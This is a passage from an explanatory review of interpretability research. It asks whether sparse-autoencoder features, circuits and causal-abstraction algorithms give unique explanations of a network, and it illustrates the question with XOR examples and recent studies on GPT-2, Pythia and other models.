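| 1 of (1, 0) and 1.41 of (1, 1)/√2 | 2.41 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 3 of (0, 1) and 2.83 of (1, −1)/√2 | 5.83 | −6 + 6 = 0 |
| 2.12 of (1, 1)/√2 and 0.71 of (1, −1)/√2 | 2.83 | −1.5 + 1.5 = 0 |

The reconstruction error is zero in every row, so it doesn't distinguish the codes. A sparsity penalty would be lowest for the second code, which has the smallest sum. TopK with k = 2 allows all four codes equally, since each uses two directions.

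### When is a sparse code unique?

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them is zero even though not every weight is zero. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, give the standard rule that codes with at most m active directions are unique if the spark is greater than 2m. If two different codes of this kind gave the same hidden state, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2m directions equal to zero, which is impossible when the spark is greater than 2m.

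In the example, no two directions are parallel, but any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark is 3. Codes with two directions would need a spark of at least 5 to be unique. Codes with only one direction are unique because they need a spark of at least 3.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, state the condition as injectivity, meaning that two different sparse codes must never produce the same hidden state. Larger hidden states leave much more room for unique codes. With 4,096 numbers in the hidden state, the spark can be as high as 4,097, which is enough for unique codes with up to 2,048 active directions. It is hard to tell whether a trained dictionary comes anywhere near that, because computing the spark is infeasible for large dictionaries.

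The dictionary itself can also be unique. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem that applies when two dictionaries both meet the spark condition and both exactly reproduce a certain varied set of hidden states, with k active directions for each state. The two dictionaries must then be the same, except for the order and scale of their directions. For n directions, the theorem's set contains k·C(n, k)² states, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k directions from n. That is 72 states for four directions used two at a time, and about 10³⁶³ for 16,384 directions used 64 at a time. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but real autoencoders also leave some reconstruction error. The theorem therefore shows that a unique dictionary is possible, but doesn't guarantee that training will find one.

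### Retraining with a different random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired each feature in one run with a feature in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They did this once with the encoder's weights and once with the decoder's directions. A feature counted as shared only if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

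With 131,072 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, two runs shared only 30% of them. With 32,768 features on Pythia-160M, a small research model, two runs shared 42%, and even after nine runs about 35% of the features had appeared in only one. Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written description was a good guide to where it would be active, but the other run had no similar feature.

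Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M and, with the settings that gave the most consistent results, got an average similarity of 0.80 between paired features. An average can't be compared directly with the share of pairs above a threshold. For example, if 60% of pairs scored 1 and the rest scored 0.5, the average would be 0.80, but only 60% of pairs would score above 0.7. Their dictionary was also half the size, and Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller dictionaries overlap more. Still, the result suggests that some of the instability comes from choices that developers can change.

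Even with good settings, rare features vary more between runs than common ones. In Song and colleagues' autoencoders, the most frequently active features had an average similarity of 0.96 between runs, compared with 0.51 for the rarest. This makes it harder to explain unusual decisions, which may well depend on rare features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 for *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* because they considered two runs too few to show how stable any single feature is. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. More training reduced the share of unstable features until it levelled off at around 8%.

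Individual unstable features rarely reappeared in another run, but together they covered much the same part of the hidden-state space every time. Many different pairs of axes can describe the same plane, and the features seem to vary between runs in a similar way. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders reliably found the other 80, but not those 20. In GPT-2, removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many.

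The share of features that are stable across training runs can depend heavily on the number of active directions. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, did three training runs at each setting on Pythia-70M. About 64% of features were stable with 64 active directions, 56% with 128 and 3% with 256. Using only a single run, their formula ranked a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time. The best predictor was how close a feature was to others in the same dictionary. Crowded features were more stable, which was the opposite of what they had expected.

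Studies agree less about which type of autoencoder is most stable. Gerasimov and colleagues found 81% of features stable with a sparsity penalty and 52% with TopK, though the penalty gave worse reconstructions. Paulo and Belrose also found penalty-based autoencoders more stable. Song and colleagues found the reverse, partly because many features in their penalty-based autoencoder were rarely active.

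Good reconstruction doesn't show that the features are unique either. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that closely matched those from the large run rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, although the reconstructions were already nearly as good with 5 million.

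### Larger and smaller dictionaries

Changing the size of the dictionary can split features or merge them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, cite a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that became three features in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. They explain that features merge because the sparsity penalty is lower when fewer directions are active. A small dictionary might have directions for three colours and three shapes, and describe a blue square with two active directions. A larger one can have a separate direction for each of the nine combinations, so it needs only one active direction per input.

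The XOR network is a simple example of this. If only one direction may be active at a time, the hidden states (1, 0) and (2, 1) each need their own direction, which we could label "exactly one input is 1" and "both inputs are 1". If two may be active at once, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are enough to represent both states, and there is no longer a direction for "both inputs are 1".

Leask and colleagues looked for merged features in GPT-2 by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of the first. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, another model picked that feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. Larger dictionaries also contained features, such as one for the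 phrase "make sure", that had no counterpart in smaller ones. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete set of indivisible features.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that if a model's hidden states are sparse sums of directions from a well-behaved dictionary, and the inputs combine those directions in enough ways, that dictionary is essentially the only efficient one. Any smaller dictionary that reproduced the states exactly would need at least twice as many active directions for some inputs. Their theory predicts that larger autoencoders will keep the common features found by smaller ones and add rarer features.

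In one study, autoencoders of different sizes were trained on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072. Some features, including one for the initial letter "a", split at medium sizes but came back at larger ones. This splitting disappeared when the smaller autoencoders could use as many active directions as the largest, so it may have come from setting that number, k, too low.

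This is good evidence that common features aren't just a product of dictionary size. But 70% of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, or roughly 2% of the largest dictionary, so the result provides little evidence about the rest. It's also unclear how far it applies to the hidden states of models that write text.

### The same dictionary with different codes

Even if every run found the same dictionary, the codes could still differ. In the two-dimensional example, one encoder could represent the state (2, 1) with (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another could use (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2. Their dictionaries and reconstructions would be identical, but their active features would differ. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that this can happen in general, using a similar set of four directions in one plane.

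A condition called restricted isometry prevents it. The condition says that the decoder roughly preserves the length of every sparse code:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

Here D is the dictionary and δ is a small number. The condition requires any small set of directions to be almost perpendicular. Codes with k active directions are unique if the condition holds with δ below 1 for all codes with up to 2k active directions. Subtracting the second code in the table from the first gives coefficients of 1 for (1, 0), 1 for (0, 1) and −1.41 for (1, 1)/√2. The squares of these coefficients add up to 4, but the directions multiplied by them add up to zero, so the condition fails.

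There are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 directions from 4,096, far too many to check. Nelson and colleagues therefore use an approximate version of the condition that covers only combinations the data produce. It pools the active directions of two randomly chosen inputs and requires the inequality to hold for every code that uses only those directions. They prove that if two autoencoders meet this condition and reconstruct well, and the data are varied enough, their dictionaries and codes nearly match, apart from order and sign. The mismatch shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. They later checked the proof by computer, found that one assumption was too weak, and repaired it.

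They then made three changes to a TopK autoencoder, one after another. They allowed negative numbers in the codes, penalised dictionaries that violated the approximate condition, and replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its code over five steps. The table shows how much the sets of active features overlapped between runs, as the number active in both divided by the number active in either:

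| Autoencoder | Code overlap, artificial data | Code overlap, Pythia-160M | Dictionary similarity, Pythia-160M | Reconstruction error, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.166 |
| With negative numbers | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.177 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.179 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.997 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.148 |

On artificial data built from a known dictionary, the full method was almost perfectly consistent. On the language model, allowing negative numbers without the penalty gave the best result. With 40 active features, it raised the number in common from about 23 to about 31. Adding the penalty lowered the overlap there but raised it on an image model, from 0.52 to 0.59. The full method gave the best reconstructions of Pythia-160M but slightly less overlap than plain TopK. Nelson and colleagues suspect that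 training fails to find the best solution on real data. Their theory usefully explains what a unique code requires, but their autoencoder doesn't yet produce one for a language model.

### Stable features and the model's own features

A feature can reappear in every run even if the model doesn't use it. If two concepts always occur together in the data, every run may merge them into one direction, even if the model treats them separately. Nelson and colleagues accept this limit and aim only for agreement between runs, which they can measure without knowing the true features.

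If training runs learn different dictionaries of features, those dictionaries can't all be the true set, but each may still contain every true feature. Song and colleagues trained autoencoders with 160 features on data built from 80. The best-matching learned features had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true ones, while the similarity between runs was only 0.77. The spare features gave each run several good ways to represent the same data.

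A sparse autoencoder can explain most of the variation in its data and still miss most of the features that generated it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on data built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that full recovery is possible under extreme sparsity, when an input almost never has more than one active feature, but language is unlikely to be that sparse.

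Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so researchers rely on indirect tests, which can be too easy to pass. Korznikov and colleagues fixed parts of some autoencoders at random values, or kept them close to random. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for how interpretable their features were, compared with 0.90 for normal ones.

The test used a language model in place of a human reader. The partly random versions scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behaviour through its features.

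Agreement between runs is harder to get by accident than a high interpretability score. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. The features could still get high interpretability scores, but the share that reappeared across runs fell sharply. Stability is therefore worth checking, though it can't prove that a feature is real.

### Tracing an output through features

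An explanation that names features depends on the dictionary and the encoder as well as on the model. For example, the XOR network outputs 0 for the input (1, 1). The direction (0, 1) contributes −2 to this output with the first code in the table, −6 with the third, and nothing with the other two. The hidden state and the output are the same with all four codes, and each code's contributions add up to 0.

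Real autoencoders also leave out part of the hidden state. Those that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 explained about 89% of the hidden state's variation, so a complete trace would need an extra term for the unlabelled remainder.

Someone who explains a decision this way should at least report which autoencoder they used, its size and its number of active directions, and repeat the analysis with a few other seeds. If the same feature appears each time, the explanation probably doesn't depend on the seed, though it may still depend on the size of the dictionary. If only the surrounding group of directions is stable, it's safer to name the group. Song and colleagues warn that circuits, the parts of a network that supposedly carry out a task, are also suspect if the features they are built from change from run to run.

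## Does a network perform a task through one circuit?

Many circuits in one network can pass the usual tests for the same task, so finding one doesn't show that it is the only one. Two such circuits may share almost no connections. Researchers disagree about whether they are separate mechanisms or different outlines of a single mechanism, and the answer may depend on the task.

### Finding and testing a circuit

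A circuit is a part of a network's computation graph that supposedly carries out a task. In a transformer, the graph's nodes are usually attention heads and MLP blocks, the small feedforward networks that follow each attention layer. Each node adds its output to a running state, which later nodes take as input. An edge joins two nodes if the output of one can be part of the input to the other. GPT-2 Small has about 32,500 edges.

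Circuit researchers often use the indirect object identification task, which Kevin Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022. The model reads a sentence such as "After John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to continue with "Mary". A circuit gets the sentence right if it gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", so guessing between the two names would be right half the time.

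Researchers test a circuit by switching off other parts of the network. Zero ablation sets an activation to zero, while patching replaces it with the value from a run on a different input, such as the same sentence ending in "Mary gave a drink to". Patching disrupts the network less because it removes only the information that differs between the two inputs.

A circuit is sufficient if the network can still do the task when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. It is necessary if the network fails when they ablate only the circuit.

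The XOR network has two hidden units, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). Suppose we add a third hidden unit, h3, that copies h1, and change the output to h1 + h3 − 4·h2.

An output above 0.5 counts as 1, and anything else counts as 0. Setting some of the units to zero gives these results:

| Units removed | Output for (0, 0) | Output for (0, 1) or (1, 0) | Output for (1, 1) | Correct answers |
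|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 of 4 |
| h1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 4 of 4 |
| h3 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 4 of 4 |
| h2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 of 4 |
| h1 and h3 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 2 of 4 |

Removing h1 or h3 alone changes no answers because of overdetermination, as in the 9–0 vote. Someone who tests one unit at a time would therefore conclude that neither matters. Removing both shows that the network needs at least one of them.

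The network has two small circuits, h1 with h2 and h3 with h2, and each is sufficient by itself. Each also passes the necessity test, because removing it leaves a single unit that gets (1, 1) wrong. A circuit can therefore pass both tests without being unique.

Some search programs try removing parts one at a time and keep only those whose removal noticeably changes the output. On this network, such a program would remove whichever of h1 and h3 it tried first and then have to keep the other. ACDC, a widely used program of this type, also finds different circuits in GPT-2 depending on the search order. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, ran it several times on the indirect-object task, changing only the order in which it examined the attention heads within each layer. Of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 174 appeared in all of them.

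A network can also contain backups that do nothing until another part fails. Suppose the original XOR network had a later unit that computed ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1 − h2), with the same outgoing weight as h2. This unit would output zero as long as h2 worked normally. If we set h2 to zero, the later unit would compute what h2 used to, and the network's outputs would stay the same.

Chen and colleagues recount two discoveries of self-repair in networks. Kevin Wang and colleagues found attention heads in GPT-2 that take over when researchers ablate the heads that normally supply the name. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues described the "hydra effect", in which another component compensates for the loss of an important head or layer. Self-repair can make a part look unimportant in an ablation test even though the model relies on it in a normal run.

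### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they used it to test the two main ways of looking for an explanation.

One way to explain how a network performs a task is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Researchers ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each unit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", by splitting its values into low and high. An interpretation was valid if the gates matched the network's calculation at every step. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

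The three-unit network above shows how a circuit can have several readings. The unit h1 takes the values 0, 1 and 2. With a cutoff between 0 and 1, it means "x1 or x2", and with a cutoff between 1 and 2, it means "x1 and x2". The same is true of h3, while h2 can only mean "and". At least one unit must mean "or", because otherwise the gates couldn't distinguish (0, 0) from (1, 0). The circuit with h1 and h2 therefore has one valid reading, as does the one with h3 and h2, while the full network has three. That makes five explanations when we only remove whole units, and removing single connections would add more.

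The other way is to choose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues chose two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of units that could represent the intermediate steps. They tested each match for causal abstraction by replacing the units' values with those from another input and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the network.

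These numbers somewhat overstate the variety. The 85 circuits aren't necessarily separate mechanisms, because one perfect circuit can contain another, as the full three-unit network contains the two smaller circuits. But many of the explanations assign different logic to the same units, so they can't all be right about what those units compute.

Larger networks had far more explanations. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median for algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. The circuit figures are underestimates because the researchers tried only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm match.

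Training a network on more tasks had the opposite effect. The researchers trained networks with three units per layer to compute between one and six logic gates at once. The number of explanations for each gate fell significantly up to four gates, probably because a network that computes more gates has less spare capacity. It's hard to say what this implies for language models, which perform many more tasks but are also much larger.

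*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up on similar networks, also found more equivalent circuits when the hidden layers were wider. Training methods that encourage sparse networks were only weakly associated with unique circuits. Simpler tasks led networks to use a single causal pathway but increased the number of redundant circuits, so a network can have many circuits and still use one pathway.

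Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Each of these can complete any valid circuit in the earlier layers, so if the earlier layers contain at least one, the whole network has at least 3,209. The experiment shows that the problem also occurs with more realistic data, but it provides little evidence about wide layers, because the hidden layers in which the researchers found these circuits had only three units each.

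### Two circuits for one task in GPT-2

Nobody can check every circuit in a language model, so Chen and colleagues searched for circuits that differed from each other. Their program gives each edge a number that determines whether the circuit keeps it, then adjusts these numbers to minimise a weighted sum of four things: the circuit's error on the task, its size, how well the rest of the network performs without it, and its overlap with circuits from earlier searches. All edges outside the circuit carry zeros, so the circuit has to perform the task by itself. The researchers call a circuit that can do this a "sheaf".

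On the indirect-object task, they found two such circuits in GPT-2, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both circuits got every sentence right but shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appeared in either one. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46 edges.

When the researchers removed either circuit, the rest of the network got about 46% of the sentences right, slightly worse than guessing. Each circuit therefore passed the necessity test, even though most of the other circuit remained. The 96 shared edges may explain this, since they could play the same role as h2 in the three-unit network.

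The circuits still shared 64% of their components, so they differed mainly in how those components were connected. The penalty on overlap had a large effect. Without it, two searches from different random seeds produced circuits that overlapped by 18.5%.

The pattern held for other tasks in English grammar and code completion. Pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

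Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task are already active when the model runs normally. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because it shows only that each circuit works when the rest of the model is off. A program that can choose freely among 32,500 edges might combine them into a circuit that the full model rarely uses.

They then looked for a core that every circuit needs. In 20 searches on the indirect-object task, 11 edges appeared in every circuit. This overlap is very unlikely to be a coincidence, since each circuit contained only about 3% of all edges. The 11 edges alone got over 90% of the sentences right. Three of them, which form a chain from input to output, got 86.7% right.

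The researchers next removed these three edges from the full model:

| Edges removed from the full model | Sentences right |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Input to first MLP block | 99.9% |
| First MLP block to a late attention head | 99.9% |
| That attention head to the output | 99.8% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Removing one edge breaks the chain but hardly affects the model, so the model must have another way to get the answer. Removing two makes the model perform much worse than guessing, so it usually ranks the wrong name above the right one. If the edges mattered only as links in this chain, removing a second one would make no difference, so they probably belong to other routes as well. A researcher who tested only single edges would have concluded that none of the three mattered.

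When the researchers barred all three edges from the search, they could no longer find a circuit with an accuracy above 80%. With the edges still barred, they did find accurate circuits when they ran separate searches on sentences that begin with the giver's name ("John and Mary") and sentences that begin with the receiver's ("Mary and John"). A circuit that handles both word orders seems to need the core, while a circuit for only one of them doesn't. So whether GPT-2 has an indispensable core for this task depends on whether we count it as one task or two.

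### Why so many circuits could fit

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect several circuits. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the score of the correct name, and four edges add 1, 2, 3 and 4. There are six ways to choose two edges but only five possible totals, from 3 to 7, so at least two choices must have the same total. Here, 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both equal 5, and these two circuits share no edges.

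In the general argument, each edge contributes a list of D numbers, one for every score on every test sentence, and a circuit's scores are the sums of its edges' contributions. If every number is at most B in absolute value, each score of a circuit with s edges lies between −sB and sB. Dividing each of the D ranges into steps of size δ gives roughly (2sB/δ + 1)ᴰ cells. If there are more possible circuits than cells, at least two circuits must fall into the same cell, so each of their scores differs by at most δ.

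Only a limited number of circuits can share most of any given circuit's edges. If a cell contains more circuits than that, at least two of them must have little overlap.

Finally, suppose the full model's top score always exceeds the next by at least γ. If each of a circuit's scores differs from the full model's by less than γ/2, the circuit gives the same top answer.

The proof ignores normalisation, so that the edges' contributions add up. It also assumes that each edge has roughly the same effect on a given sentence whichever other edges are present, and that each circuit's scores stay close to those of the full model.

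The assumption about fixed effects is doubtful when a search removes 97% of the edges, because what one edge carries depends on what earlier edges supplied. The assumption about closeness to the full model is a bigger problem, because it assumes much of what the theorem is supposed to prove. Counting proves that two circuits have similar scores, but both could be wrong. In the example with four edges, if the correct total were 7, only one pair would reach it.

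Each extra test sentence also multiplies the number of cells, which weakens the guarantee. The argument makes multiple circuits less surprising, but the experiments are much better evidence that they exist.

### Different circuits, same computation?

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, also found that circuits vary, but they reached a different conclusion. In their copying task, the model reads five random words and a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to predict the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture of all four. The researchers ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions on each of five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

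In the largest model, circuits from different conditions overlapped by 37% on average. Circuits from the same condition, extracted with fresh samples of words, overlapped by only 39%, so the low overlap between conditions is weak evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently.

To test whether the remaining differences mattered, the researchers started with a strict core of edges that appeared in all five conditions, then added the edges that appeared in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that condition and by an average of 73 points on the others. Edges that seemed specific to rare words therefore helped almost as much with common words.

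They also replaced the model's hidden state with one from a run on words from a different band. In the four larger models, the output followed the new state at least 94% of the time, and the replacement worked equally well when both runs used words from the same band.

The strict core alone recovered 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% in every model except the smallest. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

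The same tests can detect a real difference between mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on the first token. In six of these models, direct ablation confirmed that copying and recall relied on different components. The circuits for the two tasks had little overlap, and edges found only for one task did not help with the other.

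The circuits for different frequency bands weren't perfectly interchangeable, though. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, while circuits for more common words were 72% accurate on rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the others.

Both studies show that the circuit found by a single search isn't the only possible one. They reach different conclusions about whether the circuits are separate mechanisms, and differences in method could explain much of this disagreement.

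One difference is how they define a shared core. Chen and colleagues used a strict criterion, counting only edges that appeared in all 20 searches. A useful edge that each search has a 90% chance of finding has only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20. GPT-2 could therefore have a large core of edges that appear in most circuits, like the one in the Pythia models. Even the 11 edges that appeared every time were nearly sufficient.

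The searches also had different goals. Chen and colleagues rewarded their program for avoiding edges it had already used, while ACDC is designed to preserve the model's whole list of probabilities. There are probably more ways for a circuit to favor the right name than to reproduce the whole list. In another experiment by Chen and colleagues, using a program called Edge Pruning, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 34% when the search had to match the whole list, and by 6% when it only had to get the name right.

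The two studies also set different standards for a working circuit because they use different ablation methods. A circuit that works under zero ablation can do the task alone, while one that works under patching may depend on information that both inputs share. When Bayat Makou and colleagues switched to zero ablation, the performance of circuits from the three largest models fell to near chance.

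The copying task requires one fairly well understood operation, whereas the indirect-object task has two word orders, and a model might use more than one strategy for it.

Comparing edges can't settle whether a network uses one mechanism or several, because two circuits may pass the same information along different routes. Chen and colleagues compared which edges their circuits used, but a better test would be to swap hidden states between the circuits, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did between frequency bands. For now, the evidence for a single mechanism is good for copying and weaker for subject–verb agreement. The evidence for several mechanisms in GPT-2 is suggestive. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their results don't rule out independent pathways inside the model.

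The way a circuit is tested can also hide these differences. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing edges if any one of them is in the circuit. Under this rule, the accuracy of the strict core in the largest Pythia model rose by 85 percentage points. A circuit can therefore look almost complete because the test includes many edges that the search did not select.

### From a task to one decision

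Even a reliable circuit for a task may reveal little about one decision, because it may consist of parts that the model needs for every task. Similarly, unplugging a computer stops it from adding numbers, but studying the plug wouldn't show how it adds.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for this problem in five language models. Their six tasks included adding numbers, identifying indirect objects and answering school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated the importance of every attention head and MLP block and selected the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of its examples.

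These circuits were consistent across examples, typically covering 89% of the components selected for a given example. But they weren't specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks.

Li and Subramani found the opposite when they used individual neurons, the units inside the MLP blocks. Ablating a task's own neurons reduced performance by 29 points more than ablating another task's. But a task's circuit typically included only 4% of the neurons selected for an example, so the neurons that mattered mostly differed from one example to the next. Features from sparse autoencoders, which they tested in only one model, gave similar results.

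The choice of method also made a large difference. Estimating importance in another way gave a component circuit for the same task that overlapped with the original one by only 23% on average. That is less than the 56% overlap between circuits found with the original method for two different tasks.

An explanation based on components may therefore apply to almost any decision the model makes, while one based on neurons may apply only to the decision at hand. Even for that one decision, more than one set of neurons may provide an explanation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studied questions that require an intermediate step, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The intermediate step is Simba, and the answer is Scar.

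For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote them with their values from a run on the simpler question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In 28 of 32 cases across three small language models, the model then ranked the intermediate answer above the correct one. Overwriting 12 random neurons never had this effect.

Twelve neurons have 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. For the Lion King question, four neurons were enough to change the answer in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. The thousands of neurons that Yavuz didn't select may include further alternatives.

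Separate subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the correct answer had a small lead, and in 4 of the 13 where it had a large one. The finding is tentative, because Yavuz chose the dividing line between small and large leads after seeing some of the results, but it is plausible, since several small effects might each be enough to reverse a close decision.

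The 12 neurons had much less effect on other questions than on their own question, so they were at least partly specific to that decision. But overwriting them with values from an unrelated question also weakened the correct answer considerably. Part of the effect therefore came from disrupting the calculation, not from inserting the idea of Simba.

In another experiment, Yavuz gave a small model questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' values with values from other questions also had almost no effect, because these neurons were nearly constant from one question to the next. The 27% reduction is therefore not good evidence that they helped the model identify the right city.

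A unit that always outputs 5 could behave the same way. If a later layer subtracts 5, setting the unit to zero disrupts everything after it, even though the unit carries no information about the input. The model depends on the unit, but its output doesn't explain why the model answered Paris instead of Stockholm.

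## Can several algorithms describe the same network?

Several algorithms can describe the same network, even if each must predict what happens when someone overwrites part of the network's hidden state. One may be a less detailed version of another, but two algorithms that pass this test can also contradict each other. More algorithms pass when we have more freedom in how we match their steps to the network's hidden state. With no restrictions on this matching, almost any algorithm that solves the task will pass.

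### Matching an algorithm to a network

An algorithm here is a set of variables that we compute in order from the input. One algorithm for XOR computes whether at least one input is 1 (OR) and whether both are (AND), then outputs 1 if OR is true and AND is false. To claim that a network implements this algorithm, we have to identify the part of the hidden state that holds each variable.

Researchers test such a claim with an interchange intervention, which uses two inputs called the base and the source:

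1. Run the network on the source and record the numbers that supposedly hold the variable.
2. Run the network on the base, replace the same numbers with the recorded ones, and let the run finish.
3. Run the algorithm on the base, but give the variable the value it has for the source.
4. Check whether the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of tests in which the algorithm and the network agree. If they always agree, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, at least for interventions of this kind. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, regard an algorithm with 100% accuracy as a faithful explanation of how the network behaves under the interventions tested. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement alone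 doesn't show where the network represents each variable. Researchers therefore usually require each variable to have its own block of numbers.

An algorithm's variables need not correspond to single units in the network. Suppose an algorithm has variables p and q, and a layer's two units hold p + q and p − q. Replacing the value of either unit changes both variables. An alignment map rewrites the hidden state as a new list of numbers, here p and q, so we can replace p without changing q and then convert the list back into a hidden state. The map must be reversible, so that every list corresponds to exactly one hidden state.

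In 2023 Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the map. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer and how many numbers represent each variable. DAS then carries out many interchange interventions, compares the network's answers with the algorithm's, and adjusts the map by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch, while the network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures the accuracy on new pairs of inputs. In the original method the map is a rotation, so each variable corresponds to one or more directions in the hidden state.

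### Two readings of the XOR network

The original XOR network outputs h1 − 2·h2, and we again count anything above 0.5 as 1. We can read its two hidden units in two ways:

- **Gates:** h1 is OR and h2 is AND. The answer is 1 if OR is true and AND is false.
- **Count:** h1 is the number of inputs that are 1, and h2 is the excess of that number over one. The output is the count minus twice the excess.

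Copying h1 or h2 from one run into another can produce six hidden states. For example, if the base input is (0, 0) and the source input is (1, 1), copying h1 gives the state (2, 0), which never occurs in a normal run on binary inputs.

| h1 | h2 | Exact output | Network's answer | Answer from the gates | Output from the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
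| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

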